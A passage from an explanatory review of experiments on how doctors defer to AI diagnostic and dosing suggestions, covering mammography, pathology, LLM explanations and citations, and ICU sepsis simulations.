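|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, radiologists with five months' experience did almost as well as those with nearly 11 years. The beginners were probably relying on the correct suggestions too, since it is hard to believe they would have done so well unaided. If so, much of their 60-point drop when the suggestion was wrong came from losing that help. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. They also didn't ask the radiologists for a category before showing them the suggestion, so the result fits anchoring at least as well as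 deference.

The size of the drop also depends on the task, in which a radiologist who is one BI-RADS grade off counts as wrong. The inexperienced group differed most from the others when the suggested category was too high, an error that tends to cause unnecessary follow-up more than missed cancers. Few hospitals would knowingly keep a system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists defer to wrong suggestions in practice.

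### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Two experiments by Vinas and colleagues on a fictitious disease showed that doctors can go on trusting an AI even when their patients' outcomes contradict it. Each of the 223 doctors saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 labeled "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 labeled "less sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

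The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Label | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
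|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors sensibly followed the labels at first, when they had nothing else to go on, but they were wrong to keep believing them. In the first experiment, their own decisions made the labels look right. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others, which means that about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. A doctor who didn't allow for how many she had treated in each group would have thought the AI's prediction was correct. She also had only three or so untreated "highly sensitive" patients, far too few to judge how such patients did without the drug.

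This can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group regardless of treatment. The doctors may have counted the patients who got better after taking the drug, about 16 in one group and 8 in the other, without asking how many would have recovered anyway.

In the first experiment, doctors who thought the AI was more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more, and neither did those with a better opinion of AI in general. This suggests that doctors' stated trust in AI poorly predicts whether they will follow it.

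The experiments support a weaker claim than the MIT group's. The doctors always saw the label before deciding, so none of them gave up a diagnosis they had already made. They were also judging who would respond to a drug, rather than what disease the patient had. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. The experiments didn't compare these labels with labels from another source. In the earlier study with lay people, Vinas and colleagues hadn't presented the labels as the work of an AI, and people believed them anyway.

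### Pathologists' estimates before and after

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants, 25 of them fully trained pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI. Two weeks later, the participants estimated it again for the same images with a working AI system's prediction on the screen. The percentage matters because genetic tests on a tumour need enough tumour DNA. If a sample has too little and the pathologist doesn't realise it, the test can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. One common test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

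In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the system's side of the 25% line that decides what happens to the patient. Of these switches, 29 were beneficial and 38 were harmful, a difference small enough to be chance. The result is still sobering because the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points.

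The 38 harmful switches were about 7% of all estimates, in line with the older studies. Like the figures from those studies, this percentage doesn't measure how often the pathologists gave up a correct estimate when the AI contradicted it. Rosbach and colleagues describe the pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own estimates, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

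The study also had no group that gave a second estimate without AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% might well estimate 27% two weeks later without AI, so a few of the 38 switches may reflect ordinary variation. Many probably do not, since the estimates after a harmful switch were off by an average of 24 percentage points.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the influence of the AI's number as anchoring, although the pathologists had already made their own estimates. The label has some merit, because few of them can have remembered those estimates after two weeks and 20 images. The AI's prediction may therefore have been the first number in their heads when they looked again.

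The researchers measured this pull with a version of the weight on advice that always lies between 0 and 1, and it averaged 0.51. This version ignores the direction of a change, so random changes of mind can look like influence. For example, the doctor in the dose example who cut her prescription from 40 mg to 30 mg, against the advice, would score 0.17 instead of −0.25.

A regression avoids that problem, and it gave a weight of 0.55 to the pathologists' earlier estimates and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. But the pathologists and the AI assessed the same images, so a second estimate made without AI would also tend to be close to the AI's prediction. The better evidence that the AI influenced the pathologists is that their estimates still shifted toward its prediction, though less, when its advice was poor.

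Half of the estimates in each round had a 10-second countdown. Time pressure raised the average weight on advice from 0.48 to 0.54, but there were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown. The errors after those switches were larger under time pressure, at 28 points compared with 19. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that haste makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied so widely, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases, not a timer.

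This study didn't test false confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues had looked at the related problem of confirmation bias in an earlier experiment.

### Experience and training

Experience seems to give doctors who read medical images some protection against wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study lost 37 points and the beginners lost 60. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said he had expected the less experienced to be swayed and was surprised that the experts were too. In the researchers' model of the pathologists, those with more than 15 years in the field put about 0.18 less weight on the AI's advice than those with under five, but only two participants were in the under-five group, so the estimate for that group is mostly extrapolation. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a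 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their first diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed.

The clearest comparison comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 when they saw the false mark. Correct ratings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

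Because the same people read the same scans, at least 12 of the inexperienced readers' 19 correct readings (63%) must have changed. This figure approximates the harmful switch rate, which is missing from the older studies, but it counts a reading as changed even if the reader became only slightly suspicious. With so few readers in each group, one expert who was unusually resistant to suggestion could noticeably change the results.

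Beginners may do badly partly because they can't yet do the task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found that misleading AI estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. But even with correct AI estimates, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the malignant cases. Low confidence probably contributes too. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

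Roy and colleagues cite an older result from Povyakalo and colleagues that points the other way. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least skilled readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most skilled. The best readers have the most correct answers to lose and the fewest mistakes for the software to fix, so it can lower their accuracy overall even if they defer to it less often than beginners do.

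Experience also has to be relevant to the case to help. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had practiced for an average of 13 years in one experiment and 11 in the other, but they made the same mistakes as lay people. A radiologist can compare a suggestion with thousands of mammograms she has seen, but these doctors had no past cases to draw on because the disease was fictitious. A doctor facing a rare condition or a new drug may be in much the same position.

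In the Pakistan trial, planted errors misled physicians even after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's answers. Bihorac points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. Without the course, the gap might have been 25 points, or the same 14. It might even have made the physicians readier to consult ChatGPT. Qazi's group has since run a trial of a behavioural nudge, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, but all 72 of its physicians had AI training too.

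## Why wrong advice convinces: tone, explanations and source

Doctors sometimes give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. The MIT group's third premise is that doctors do this partly because the suggestion looks certain.

The emergency doctor could be swayed by the 92% on her screen or by flat wording, but also by a paragraph of reasoning, by the fact that the advice comes from an AI, or by the system's good record. To find out which of these matters, researchers would have to show many doctors the same patient and the same wrong diagnosis, ask for their own diagnosis first, and randomly vary one feature at a time:

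| Possible cause | One group sees | The other group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "Heart attack, 60%" | "Heart attack, 95%" |
| Wording | "This could be a heart attack" | "This is a heart attack" |
| Explanation | The diagnosis alone | The diagnosis with a paragraph of reasoning |
| The AI label | "Suggested by a colleague" | "Suggested by AI" |
| Reputation | "Right in 70% of past cases" | "Right in 95% of past cases" |

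Stated confidence and wording test the premise most directly, because an explanation or a good track record also gives the doctor some real evidence. But researchers have tested stated confidence and wording least with clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nineteen studies tested explanations, two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was, and two tested its style of communication. Only three of the 45 used LLMs.

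The premise that overconfident AI steers doctors toward wrong decisions is only partly established. There is good experimental evidence that clinicians follow an instruction more readily than a neutral warning, and weaker evidence that they are less likely to follow advice when the software shows low confidence. There is hardly any direct evidence that a doctor is more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the software gives a wrong one with 95% confidence instead of 60%. This is mostly inferred from experiments with lay people, which had mixed results.

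### Stated confidence

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested both stated confidence and explanations, though their participants were 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth year. Each student had to pick the right drug from five in 15 written cases, a task that concerned treatment more than diagnosis. They made 3,855 decisions in all. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right in 73% of cases, and divided the points again. The researchers paid them more for accurate answers.

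Each student saw the advice in one of four randomly assigned formats. The advice named either a single drug or the AI's top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, and came with or without an explanation. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Format of the advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
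| Two drugs with percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with percentages, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, the percentages made students more cautious about both good and bad advice. The rate at which they gave the correct drug rose about eight percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell three points when it was right. The two effects cancelled out because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong.

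The students were more easily swayed by a drug name shown without a confidence level than by one shown with "70%". They apparently took the bare name as a fairly sure answer. If doctors do the same, a system can look certain simply by leaving out its uncertainty.

However, the comparison is flawed because the percentages came with a second drug, which was presumably sometimes right when the AI's first choice was wrong. Some students may have done better because of this hint rather than the more modest presentation. The experiment also did not include a randomized comparison of low and high percentages.

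*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested how low and high AI confidence percentages affected 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with the help of an AI that was right about 80% of the time. In the first round with the AI they saw only its answer, and in later rounds they also saw its probability for each category. When the highest probability was below 90%, they trusted the AI 0.16 points less on a five-point scale than when it showed no probabilities, and agreed with it 0.19 points less. They also took longer. A probability of 90% or more raised trust and agreement by only about 0.1 points, which could be chance.

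The paper's abstract nonetheless states that high confidence "substantially increased trust" and led to overreliance. The claim about overreliance rests on a 1.5-point fall in accuracy at high confidence, which the results table marks as statistically significant. The same table marks an 8.7-point fall at low confidence as far from significant. This is hard to believe because the trust ratings for low and high confidence had almost the same margin of error. Two of the figures were probably swapped, but it is unclear from the table whether they were the falls in accuracy or their significance levels. Clinicians did much worse when the AI showed high confidence if the falls were swapped, but worse when it showed low confidence if the significance levels were.

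The second possibility would be unsurprising, because an AI tends to give lower confidence figures for difficult images. Rezaeian and colleagues showed the figures their AI had computed rather than assigning them at random, so any effect of the number is mixed up with the effect of the image's difficulty.

The two studies of displayed certainty in the review by Jackson and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Knoery and colleagues (2019) studied a computer that looks for heart attacks in ECGs, which is close to the emergency doctor's situation. Showing the computer's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it showed high certainty. The reviewers call this a possible sign of automation bias. Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that explanations of low-certainty advice on chest X-rays helped experts but not non-experts.

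### Wording

The best evidence that wording alone can sway clinicians comes from a study of emergency response decisions rather than diagnoses. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

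Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men, or from an unbiased version. The advice was worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The biased model's instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians did so by 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.4). Its flag had no detectable effect (0.9, interval 0.6 to 1.3). Clinicians without AI showed no bias against Black or Muslim men. Those who received the biased instructions had about 50% higher odds of calling the police on these men, while those who saw the biased flags showed no significant bias.

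Good advice also had less effect as a flag than as an instruction, but it still influenced clinicians. With the unbiased model, the instruction multiplied their odds of calling the police by 2.7, while the flag multiplied them by 1.6.

This experiment supports a claim similar to the third premise. The flag was no less certain than the instruction, but it left the clinicians to decide what to do about the risk. A diagnosis falls between the two. "Heart attack" describes the patient's condition without specifying a treatment, but in an emergency department the treatment follows almost automatically. The two versions also differed when the model classified medical help as sufficient, since the instruction recommended medical help and the flag didn't appear.

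Experiments that vary how sure an AI sounds have mostly used lay people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 US adults judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The responses were sparse or detailed, and their wording ranged from hedged ("might") to emphatic ("clearly", "proven"). Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. Emphatic ones also changed beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides.

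That fits poorly with the simplest version of the premise, in which the surest-sounding answer does the most damage. A wrong diagnosis in a measured tone, with plenty of detail, might persuade more doctors than a blunt one. The earlier experiments on lay people that Wu and colleagues summarise give the premise more support. In one, people were more likely to check the facts themselves when the AI wrote that it wasn't sure. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

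These results and the ultrasound study suggest that expressing doubt makes people more careful, while adding emphasis to an answer that already sounds fairly sure has little effect. This pattern is plausible, but the studies used very different tasks, and only the ultrasound study tested clinicians.

Doctors may also be harder to persuade than the public. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, participants kept their correct first answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one, a harmful switch rate of about 14%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 10% of cases. In an earlier experiment, members of the public classifying paintings by period were more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks were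 too different for a fair comparison, but a tone that sways lay people may not sway specialists as much.

### Explanations

People often expect explanations to protect doctors, since a doctor who can see the AI's reasoning has a chance to spot the flaw in it. The 257 students benefited from explanations on average, but not for that reason. When the AI was right, an explanation raised the probability they gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. At the AI's accuracy of 73%, the net effect is

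$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

in favour of explanations. If the two effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than 44% of the time, which is where the gains and losses balance.

That average doesn't show which students gained and which lost, so the next table separates them by whether their first choice was correct. It again shows the final probability they gave to the correct drug.

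| First choice | AI | Without explanation | With explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Nearly all the benefit of explanations came among students whose first answer was wrong, and most of the harm came among students whose first answer was right. For a student who is already right, the AI would have to be correct about 96% of the time for explanations to do more good than harm. But neither a student nor the emergency doctor knows in advance whether her own answer is right.

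The AI's advice was very persuasive even without an explanation. Students who had considered the correct drug the most likely gave it an average probability of only 35.7% after the AI simply named a different one. Explanations made this worse, but they probably weren't the main reason students changed their minds.

Khanna and colleagues think explanations mislead because an LLM writes equally fluent reasoning for right and wrong answers, and readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy. They assume the equal fluency in their mathematical model. Their account fits the finding that explanations made students surer of their answers even when the advice was wrong. Certainty was scored from 0.2 (points spread evenly over the five drugs) to 1 (all points on one drug). After wrong advice, it was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one.

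They also conclude that percentages make explanations more dangerous, because explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points when the advice included percentages and by 3.1 when it didn't. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. As the first table shows, students who saw percentages still did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single drug, with or without an explanation, though their advantage was smaller when there was an explanation.

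Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students with above-average accuracy and below-average confidence, cutting their probability of choosing the correct drug from 22.4% to 10.0%. This was an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, a junior doctor who correctly but tentatively suspects a torn aorta is in much the same position.

Image-based explanations have a different weakness. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI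 raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with a heatmap overlaid on the chest X-ray to mark the areas the AI relied on.

The researchers also built AIs with deliberate biases, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps did little to help, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density of elderly patients. Jabbour pointed out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. In this case, she has to realise that highlighted bones mean the AI's prediction is based on the patient's age, and then discount a diagnosis that may look reasonable.

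A written explanation can give reasons for the wrong answer, whereas a heatmap only highlights part of an image. So it is unsurprising that the students' explanations did harm, while the heatmaps just failed to prevent it.

Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and two of these also found improved performance, the same pattern as among the students.

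One of those two is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who didn't. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. A study like this can be a good reason to add explanations to a system, even though they make some of its mistakes more convincing.

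The layout of an explanation can also affect trust without affecting decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a conversational AI that gave explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the AI most when it used highlighted text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 95% even when the AI made more mistakes, so the experiment had little room to detect a difference.

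### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

LLMs for doctors increasingly cite guidelines and articles, which doctors can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use these citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

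This design allows a proper calculation of the switch rates. Physicians adopted the LLM's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong, a harmful switch rate of 35%. The rate depended heavily on how they had rated the sources:

| Physician's view of the sources | Harmful switches | Beneficial switches |
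|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the LLM's answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| None supports it | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, the physicians almost always kept their own answer, however fluent the LLM was. This suggests that they were looking for evidence rather than simply deferring to a machine. Sometimes they misjudged that evidence, or found a source that really did support the wrong answer.

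Relying on the sources was also sensible. When most of the physicians who rated the sources found at least one that supported the LLM's answer, the LLM was right on 93% of questions, compared with 66% of the other questions.

The contrast between 8% and 65% doesn't prove that the citations caused the switches, because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. A physician who was already starting to doubt her own answer may have read the sources more generously, although she was instructed to judge them separately from the answer. Questions with plausible sources for a wrong answer may also be harder. A better test would be to show physicians the same wrong answer with different sources, and to show some of them no sources.

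### The AI label and the system's reputation

If doctors followed wrong advice because they saw the machine as an authority, the same advice should mislead them less when they believed it came from a person. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 265 physicians in the US and Canada, 138 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

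Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. Doctors' opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice, as Vinas and colleagues also found.

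Individual physicians differed in how they handled wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice right and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Some physicians may have got these cases wrong even without the advice. The experiment could not measure how many, because it did not record a diagnosis before the advice or include a group that worked without advice.

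These results count against the idea that machines have a special authority over physicians. Authority in general may still matter, because an experienced radiologist has plenty of it too. A fuller test would include advice from a medical student. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians anchor on whatever diagnosis they are given and look for signs that confirm it.

Labeling advice as coming from AI may make some doctors less likely to accept it. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with a negative view of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a human.

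A system's reputation for accuracy is harder to separate from its actual accuracy, and researchers have barely tried to do so in studies of clinicians. Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but had no group that started with a less reliable system. Jackson and colleagues mention one study in which clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing its performance figures. But the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment thought less of the AI's advice and were misled by it anyway, so higher trust may not lead doctors to follow more wrong advice. The MIT group's claim about reputation comes from intensive care.

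## Evidence from intensive care

The MIT group claims that doctors in intensive care units (ICUs) defer to AI systems they consider reliable, even against their own intuition. Experiments on ICU doctors support the weaker claim that AI suggestions change what these doctors prescribe and sometimes draw them toward bad treatments. But when researchers recorded doctors' decisions before showing them dangerous suggestions, the doctors refused most of the suggestions. None of the main experiments varied how reliable the system seemed, so they can't show that a reputation for reliability made anyone defer.

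### Where the claim comes from

MIT News reported the claim without naming the studies behind it. In their January paper, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues cited two works for a similar statement about radiologists and ICU staff, but neither is an experiment on ICU doctors. One is a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The four health-care experiments it pooled were about reading ECGs and checking drug orders. The other is a 2017 commentary on machine learning in medicine by Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini.

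In the March paper that prompted the warning, Arslan and colleagues gave 200 written cases to two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and scored the replies. They did not test how doctors react to the models, so any evidence about ICU doctors has to come from earlier research.

The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. The Korea Times column that added certainty as a reason for deferring put deaths from preventable medical errors in the United States at 200,000 to 400,000 a year. It said AI was meant to reduce that number but that ICU studies "show the opposite". The main ICU experiments can't show anything about deaths, because the doctors in them made decisions about written cases, old patient records or a mannequin.

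Researchers have tested AI advice on ICU doctors in several studies, nearly all of them on the treatment of sepsis.

### Why sepsis doses are the usual test

In sepsis, a patient's blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise it with fluids given through a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can let the organs fail, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and excess vasopressor can cut off the blood supply to the fingers or the gut. According to Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, sepsis affects up to 50 million people worldwide, and about a fifth of them die.

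This decision attracts AI researchers because nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, despite decades of research and international guidelines. Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the registration of a simulation study, describes the area as "poorly codified". Doctors therefore treat the same patient very differently. When Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave ICU physicians difficult written cases without any AI, the physicians chose nearly eight different treatments per case on average. Software might plausibly do better, and a doctor who is unsure has some reason to listen to it.

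The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and others introduced it in 2018. They trained it on the records of 17,083 ICU patients using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from past results which actions tend to lead to good outcomes. The records came from MIMIC, a database that Celi's group helped to build. Celi, the senior author of the MIT warning, also helped develop the technology that several of these experiments were designed around.

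Sepsis dosing is a less suitable test of the MIT group's warning, which is mainly about diagnosis, because choosing a dose is a treatment decision. There is also no agreed right dose, so researchers can't calculate a harmful switch rate. They can instead measure how far a doctor moves toward the AI's dose, check whether she rejects a dose that almost any specialist would call dangerous, or ask a panel of experts to grade her choice.

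### How far suggestions move doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how much such recommendations changed doctors' prescriptions. They gave 86 ICU doctors 16 written cases each and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. In some cases, doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI suggested, or the AI's doses with a ranking of the patient data that most influenced them.

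The table shows how much the doses in each version differed from those of doctors who had treated the same patients without advice. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Doctors also saw | Difference in fluid | Difference in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 0.04 |
| The AI's doses | 90 ml an hour | 0.05 |
| The AI's doses, explained | 85 ml an hour | 0.05 |

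The differences were statistically significant for the AI's doses, with or without the explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. The averages somewhat exaggerate the influence of all three, because they count a difference in either direction as positive. Only about 14 doctors saw each patient in each version, and two groups that small would rarely agree exactly on a sepsis dose even without advice.

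The table also doesn't show that doctors listen to an AI more than to each other. The other doctors' doses were real prescriptions and differed in size from the AI's suggestions, so the two kinds of advice weren't directly comparable. The difference between 70 ml and 90 ml is also fairly small. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where the advice was identical, labeling it as AI advice made no significant difference.

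Explanations did not increase the AI's influence on the ICU doctors, but they made the Chinese medical students much more willing to accept an AI's choice of drug. The students read fluent paragraphs of reasoning, while the ICU doctors saw a ranked list of variables, which several of them said made no physiological sense.

The experiment doesn't directly show that doctors follow advice against their own intuition, because Nagendran and colleagues compared doctors who had advice with doctors who didn't, and never asked anyone for a dose before showing the suggestion. The suggestions also came without a range or a level of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether an AI that seems certain has more influence.

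The study offers some indirect evidence about reliability, which doesn't favour the claim. Doctors with a better opinion of AI ended up only slightly closer to its doses. Their attitude accounted for less than 1% of the variation, which could be chance. Afterwards, the doctors rated how likely they would be to use such a system for sepsis, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trainees averaged 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16, so the suggestions influenced doctors who were, on the whole, not keen to use the system. However, an opinion of AI in general is different from a belief that one particular system is reliable, and that belief might matter more.

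Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors' doses became more varied when the advice was to give more than usual, and less varied when it was to give less. Perhaps some doctors accepted the higher dose while others held back. The difference could also arise because a dose can't fall below zero, which leaves low doses less room to vary.

### Dangerous suggestions in a simulated ward

The experiment by Festor and colleagues is a better test of deference because it recorded doctors' decisions both before and after the advice. The setting was also much more like a ward. In a simulation centre at Imperial College London, 38 ICU doctors each visited six simulated patients. A mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart served as the patient, and one of the researchers played the nurse.

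The doctor examined the patient, chose the doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether she wanted a second opinion from a senior colleague. A screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, and she could change her own doses. Finally, she said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. A doctor might disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

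The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor received four safe suggestions and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a very large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

| | After a safe suggestion | After an unsafe suggestion |
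|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion (40% before the advice) | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in her fluid dose | 80 ml an hour | 40 ml an hour |
| Average change in her vasopressor dose | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe suggestions. In about seven more cases, they didn't stop the suggestion but asked for senior help. The paper's abstract combines these two groups when it reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, which assumes that the senior colleague would have said no. In the remaining six or so cases, the doctor would have let a dangerous dose through without consulting anyone.

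Some doctors who would have blocked the AI's dose may still have moved their own dose toward it. After unsafe suggestions, doctors changed their vasopressor doses eight times as much as after safe ones. The unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had chosen, so moving even a small fraction of the way toward them meant a large change in dose. That fraction, called the weight on advice, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe suggestions. The doctors who moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, which suggests that the AI had made them unsure more than it had convinced them.

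The doctors stopped 29% of the safe suggestions, which matters as much as their stopping 83% of the unsafe ones. A third of the suggestions in this experiment were unsafe, but no hospital would keep a system with that record. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 suggestions they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Many of those 287 refusals would do no harm, because the doctor's own dose might be just as good, but the patients would get little benefit from the software.

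#### What the doctors looked at

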